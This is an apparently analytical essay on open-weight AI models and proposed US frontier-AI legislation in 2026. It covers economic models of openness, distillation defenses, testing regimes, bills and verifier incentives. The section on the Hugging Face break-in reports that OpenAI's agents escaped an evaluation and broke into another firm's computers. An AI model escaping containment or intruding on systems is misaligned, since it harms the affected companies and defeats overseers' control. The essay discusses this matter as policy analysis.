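Openness encourages the deployer to do more with the first model, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. Experience works the other way, because what the deployer learns about one company's model makes it cheaper to stay. The deployer stays if

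k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

where k is the strength of this learning, Q₁ is how much the deployer adapted the model in the first period, and η₁ is how open the model was. With the values that Xu and colleagues use in one of their charts, the developer's best strategy changes as learning gets stronger:

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | Fee in first period | Openness (maximum 1.5) | Deployer's later choice |
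|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches to the rival |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

If a law requires full openness, a developer that had planned to "dominate" can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low introductory fee and raises the fee to 2.5. At k = 0.26, the deployer then adapts the model 42 percent less in the first period and only about 4 percent more in the second, and total welfare falls by about 3 percent. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. In this example, it occurs only when k is above about 0.257, near the top of the range they allow. Otherwise, the requirement is harmless or beneficial. The trap may disappear if the deployer can use its experience with any company's model.

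They find a similar problem with a subsidy for using models. Under some conditions, a small subsidy leads the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less. The July letter requests public computing, which is a different kind of support, so the finding doesn't directly contradict that request, but it is a reason to watch how suppliers adjust their prices.

Both models treat openness as a business decision that a company can change when its position improves. Meta changed its decision when it moved from Llama to the closed Muse Spark. Neither model can settle the dispute between Ball and his critics, because both hold the quality of the original AI model fixed and so cannot show whether lower profits delay the next one. They also leave out harm from misuse, and they cover rules that encourage or require openness, not the restrictions officials were considering in July.

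### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Dario Amodei published his position on Anthropic's website three days after the letter. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

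He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the worst case may be a secret model that only an army has. His second concern was misuse, which he thought open weights could make worse because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He proposed tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

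Mike Masnick complained in Techdirt that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. His main objection was to the crackdown on distillation. He argued that because a test detects a dangerous capability however the developer produced it, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only handicaps cheaper competitors. He also warned that mandatory testing can become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford.

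Masnick's point about distillation would be right if every developer had to take the test. But an American law cannot easily make Moonshot take it, and slowing down a developer the law can't reach may be the only protection available. Masnick also thought that claims about K3's dependence on Fable were exaggerated. A crackdown on distillation would do little harm to open models if they depend on it only slightly. If they depend on it heavily, it would hurt them as he feared, but it would also give defenders more time.

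Anthropic would still gain commercially from a crackdown, whatever its reasons for wanting one. Nvidia, the letter's best-known supporter, would lose sales under the chip controls, which gives it a reason to oppose that part of the plan.

Evidence from the fall suggests that both measures can slow Chinese developers. In October Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation. Zhou reports that they cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent. In November the Commerce Department began restricting Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) describes limits on sales to such centers in arms-embargoed countries and license requirements for five other countries.

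According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because of the defenses against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. The report relies on unnamed sources. Z.ai did release a smaller model that month, and claimed that the model's new design let it match models three or four times its size.

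A longer wait between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose a company's models come out three months behind the leaders, and the leaders improve steadily. The company's best model is then six months behind on average if it releases every six months, and nine months behind if it releases every twelve. Other companies' releases would fill part of the gap, unless the same restrictions slowed them too.

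These delays count against the claim that nothing can slow open models. Stout dismissed chip controls as expensive speed bumps, but he also argued that closed developers should protect their own services before asking for bans. Anthropic's defenses support that advice. A company can limit distillation without a new law, but distillers will move to its rivals unless those companies limit it too.

### One test for open and closed models

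Amodei wanted tests, not assumptions, to show whether open models are riskier, but the results would depend on how officials tested the models. If they test each model with its safeguards on, an open model may pass and then become dangerous once someone removes its refusals. If they first remove the safeguards from both open and closed models, they ignore a closed company's ability to monitor its customers and may block a model it could offer safely. The most realistic choice is to test each model in the form attackers would use. Closed models would keep their safeguards and open models would not, so two models with identical abilities could get different results.

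Testing errors add to the difference. Suppose a test misses 5 percent of dangerous models, and each missed model does $100 million of harm a month. The developer of a closed model notices the harm and withdraws the model after one month, while copies of an open model keep doing harm for 24 months, until defenders have adapted. The expected harm per dangerous model tested is then $5 million if the model is closed and $120 million if it is open. To reduce the expected harm from open models to $5 million, their test could miss only about one dangerous model in 480. Regulators therefore usually have to choose between applying the same test to open and closed models and accepting the same expected harm from each.

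The gap is smaller in some cases. A closed developer may not notice the misuse, as the July letter pointed out. If an equally capable open model is already available, another one adds less harm. Defenders may also benefit more from a copy they can run themselves. For biological weapons, though, Amodei argued that an attacker might act quickly while the defense takes years, which would make the gap larger.

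So a fair rule could still burden open developers more, much as SB 1047 would have done. That alone would not make it regulatory capture, because it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before an irreversible release. But such a rule would be easy to abuse. A company that sells only closed models would gain from an unnecessarily strict standard for open ones, so it matters who designs the test and whether outsiders can check the results. Lambert wants the government to build its own capacity to evaluate models quickly, independently of the companies with the most money at stake.

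K3 might well have passed. The British and American testing institutes evaluated its cyber capabilities in July and found them significantly below those of other frontier models. Lambert and Amodei were more concerned about later models.

Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to his own plan for those models. If Moonshot refused to submit a model for testing, the United States could stop American businesses from using it, but they are not the users he fears. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, including in China, which he thought possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Without China's agreement, a testing law would cover Amazon's open models but miss most of the leading ones.

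## Late 2026: bills that could block a model

Amodei's mandatory tests would need a law. By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

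### Three bills, a Senate draft and a ban

The oldest of the three is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors. They had published a 269-page discussion draft seven weeks earlier, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Like California's SB 53, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties depend on the size of a developer and its affiliates over the previous three years.

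| Tier in the July bill | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The verifier would judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 1047 had left unclear whether courts should count benefits. If a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and it has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model would pass. If publishing the weights raises the chance to 3 percent, the expected harm is $30 billion, and the developer would have to show that publishing them adds at least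 $10 billion in benefits.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, explains that the government could step in only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk", in which case it could suspend a model's development or deployment. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this would let the government act on a present risk of a disaster that is still years away, though a court might read the clause more narrowly. Opponents worried about official discretion have more to fear from this definition than from the audits, which drew the early complaints. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the trade group NetChoice's warning that auditing and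 data-sharing rules in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk.

The sponsors repeatedly reduced how much state law their proposal would displace. The June draft would have displaced so much that the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed it. The July bill would have displaced only new state rules on the catastrophic risks it covered, and Public Knowledge endorsed it, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. In November Trahan outlined a revision that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

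The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to what Altman asked senators for in 2023.

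| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce, if the risk is imminent | New ones displaced on the risks the bill covers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Survive |
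| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | Survive |

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a different bargain for the industry, a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as mid-September. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, wrote that the bill reportedly coming from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal.

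Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, proposing to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban applies equally to open and closed developers, because it covers what a company builds, not how the company distributes it. It avoids the need to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but someone still has to recognize a forbidden system before it is finished. It also depends more than the other proposals on foreign governments doing the same.

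### Open and foreign developers

The July FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the same clause covers new fine-tuning services. The Act does not prohibit open weights. Small companies that adapt another developer's open model would stay outside both size tiers, however much that developer spent on training.

American publishers of open weights would nevertheless be regulated more strictly than most Chinese ones. Amazon, which makes the leading American open model, would probably fall into the top tier because the whole group's revenue counts. China's Z.ai doubled its revenue every year and reached $105 million in 2025, so it took in about $180 million from 2023 through 2025. That is enough for the lower tier if Z.ai also spent $1 billion on AI, but far too little for the tier in which companies need a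 verifier.

The bill covers foreign companies, since it applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but an American official cannot send an auditor into an office in Beijing without China's consent. The Commerce Department could pressure a Chinese developer's American customers and hosting companies. That might persuade the developer to comply if it wants American revenue, but it would have little effect if the developer is content to give its weights away.

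Under the bill's wording on marginal risk, a model that helps someone build a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if its assistance is "not publicly available". It is unclear whether help from a downloadable Chinese model would count as publicly available. If it did, every strong open release would shrink the law's reach over American companies, and the futility argument would become part of the statute. Another clause supports the opposite reading. It excuses a model for repeating information available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. Congress could settle the matter by using the same words in both places.

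The July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which should reassure opponents who fear that the thresholds will gradually fall until they cover startups. But the same clause is a weakness if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation. Anderljung and colleagues had considered lowering their threshold over time for that reason.

Under the MONITOR and SAFE bills, officials could block the open release of a model that is safe only while its developer monitors users, which is the same problem SB 1047 posed for open developers. SAFE's liability rule could be even harder on them. If it covers copies running on other people's machines, developers would be liable for conduct they cannot see. Limiting the rule to systems the developer operates would spare open developers but would leave some victims with nobody to sue.

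Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, most provisions would apply from July 2028. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so by about April 2027 anyone could download an open model as good as the best closed models of December 2026. That is about 15 months before the safety standards would apply. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but an emergency order cannot remove copies already on private computers.

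### "DMV for AI"

David Sacks objected to a federal approval office by calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long lines. The phrase suits MONITOR, under which developers would wait for approval, and the testing stage of SAFE. It hardly describes the July FRONTIER Act, under which a company could release its model unless Commerce intervened.

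Staffing would determine whether models had to wait for review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier plan for mandatory testing, pointed out that such a requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing center, has the capacity to carry it out. Suppose five laboratories each submit six models a year and one team needs a month for each review. The 30 reviews would require two and a half teams. An agency with two teams would finish 24 and end the year with six models waiting, the last of which would be delayed by three months. It could also clear the backlog by approving models without examining them properly. Sacks's objection is therefore partly a prediction about budgets, and the turmoil at CAISI earlier in the year made that prediction plausible.

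Still, a motor vehicle department publishes the test, gives it to everyone and issues a license to whoever passes. The administration's own release controls in June offered developers none of that. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR in effect formalizes the current approach.

An article in Fortune answered critics by comparing AI with industries that already operate under safety regulation. The comparison is partly fair. Aviation kept its safety rules after airline deregulation, so a country can regulate safety without limiting how many companies enter the market. But an AI regulator would have few disasters to study, unlike aviation regulators, who could learn from a long series of crashes. It also could not withdraw an open model from use the way they can ground a faulty aircraft.

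Sacks also attacked the main alternative to a public regulator, a self-regulatory body in which companies write the standards. He warned that it would become a "Trojan horse" against open models. For example, a standards committee could require every developer to monitor its users and be able to withdraw a model. Both rules sound neutral, but developers of open-weight models could comply with neither, so the rules would remove a competitor to the committee members that sell closed models.

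This is a serious objection to letting the companies set up their own standards body, as Clayton's task force may do, though Nvidia's presence among the six companies in the September accord would give open models at least one ally there. The objection is weaker against the bills. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to make its rules through the ordinary federal process, which gives the public notice and a chance to comment, so anyone could point out that a rule excluded open weights. Those who share Sacks's worry have a reason to prefer a public regulator to a private one, though Sacks opposed both.

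### Oligopoly and cartel

Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, warned that regulation would leave an oligopoly in control of AI. The July FRONTIER Act is a poor example of that danger. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors tied coverage to heavy AI spending to spare smaller innovators. A company at the bottom of the lower tier has spent an average of $333 million a year on AI. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 1.5 percent to that.

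The tiers may even favor newcomers too much. A developer falls into a tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion on a model, sell nothing, and remain outside both tiers. Such a laboratory could be as dangerous as OpenAI. Covering the largest spenders regardless of revenue would close the gap without affecting ordinary startups.

Lonsdale's warning applies more strongly to a part of the SAFE draft that safety advocates particularly like. The draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. Such limits could stop companies from handing AI research over entirely to AI. Suppose one company's models score 100 on some measure, a challenger's score 80, and neither may improve by more than 20 percent a year. If both improve at the limit, their scores after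 three years are 173 and 138. The challenger is still 20 percent behind, and the law forbids it to improve fast enough to catch up. A foreign developer that starts at 80 and improves by 40 percent a year passes the leader before the end of the second year.

A ceiling on capability would not freeze the companies' ranking, because challengers could keep improving until they reached it. CAISI could also set looser limits for companies that are further behind. The draft allows either approach, as well as the one that freezes the ranking. A frozen ranking may be acceptable if slowing the frontier prevents a catastrophe, but it is still a harm, separate from the fixed compliance costs that opponents usually complain about.

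The conservative commentator Erick Erickson objected to antitrust relief for the AI companies, which he regarded as permission to form a cartel. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and it may discourage laboratories from making joint safety decisions. How far Erickson is right depends on the scope of the relief. Customers lose nothing if two laboratories warn each other about a new way around their safeguards. But if the laboratories agree to hold back their next models for six months, they affect buyers as a cartel would, even if their motive is fear of a disaster. Congress could allow exchanges of safety information and leave decisions about pace to a public agency. Under SAFE, CAISI would set the speed limit, so companies would not need to agree on one.

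Anthropic circulated a bill to lawmakers, and its text leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was, and might forestall stronger rules later. This account fits Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture, the use of influence to weaken rules, much better than it fits Sacks's older accusation that Anthropic was using fear to obtain burdensome regulation.

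By November, people with opposing views on AI were making a broader charge. The MisAnthropic Statement accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" while weakening its own safety pledges. Its signatories included Nate Soares, who fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the accelerationist who writes as Beff Jezos. They presumably disagree about which regulation would be better. An article in The New Republic concluded that Congress should regulate AI with rules that the laboratories do not write. That answers the complaint about motives more directly than deregulation does, but legislators would still need technical knowledge concentrated in those laboratories.

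### Dependence on the regulated companies

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect private verifiers to supply that knowledge. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The July bill would make verifiers prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

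These are better safeguards than credit-rating agencies had before the financial crisis. They may still be too weak in such a small market. Suppose all of a verifier's clients pay the same fee, a client always leaves if the verifier fails its model, and a verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous model loses its license if anyone finds out. Strictness costs one client. Leniency risks all n of them, so it pays whenever the chance of exposure is below

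1 ÷ n

To keep a verifier honest, exposure has to be at least 20 percent likely if it has five clients and 50 percent likely if it has two. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so if several verifiers compete for their business, each will have only one or two of them as clients. More competition would then weaken the discipline that Freedman expects competition to provide. The easiest remedy is for the regulator to assign verifiers to companies, so that a strict verifier doesn't lose business.

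Dan Hendrycks, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, wrote that many AI safety groups privately agreed with it but were afraid of losing relationships or future funding, and that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured" the organizations meant to hold it accountable. Outsiders cannot check what these groups said in private, and Hendrycks was promoting the statement. But Congress should take the possibility seriously, because many of the people qualified to verify a frontier model come from this small community. A rule against financial interests would catch a verifier that owned Anthropic shares, but it might miss one that hoped for a grant or whose staff hoped for jobs.

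The institute suggested that because there are so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. SAFE uses government testing, which removes the problem of fees, but evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as the company does. It would help to move them between companies and to publish enough of their findings for outsiders to notice if they became too lenient.

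### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides found support in the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on July 23 that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs was still using the incident in November, when she complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that AI companies were policing themselves even as their models escaped from tests and broke into other firms' computers.

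Defenders of open weights replied that the danger had come from a closed laboratory. The attack on the best-known platform for sharing open models came from OpenAI's technology, and the platform had used a Chinese open model to defend itself. This is a strong argument against singling out open weights, but it fails as an argument against frontier regulation, because most of the duties in these bills fall on companies like OpenAI.

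The incident also fits poorly with a law built around releases. The agents broke out during an evaluation, so a requirement to test a model before deploying it would not have prevented the attack and might have led to it. Subramanyam's containment rules addressed the problem more directly. The July FRONTIER Act would at least have required some record of the event, since it treats loss of control as a critical safety incident regardless of how much damage follows. Its rule on catastrophic risk probably would not have applied to the damage in July, because it covers only single events that cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

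### Trump's guardrails

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, the day Trahan's revision and the SAFE outline appeared, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

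The change is smaller than it sounds. Trump came to accept that there was a risk to manage, which weakens the claim that the risk is imaginary, but he still opposed laws to manage it. The voluntary accord with six companies fits that position. The June controls fit it less well, because they were about as strict as regulation gets for the one company they affected.

Some Republicans in Congress were willing to go further. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that received the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The July bill was still in his committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control the next one, but they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

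California may act sooner. On November 18, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to improve itself. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January. Companies that spent 2025 trying to block state laws without offering a federal standard could then face a stricter California law with no national rule to replace it. Those companies may have been better off with the September Senate draft, which included an override of state law.
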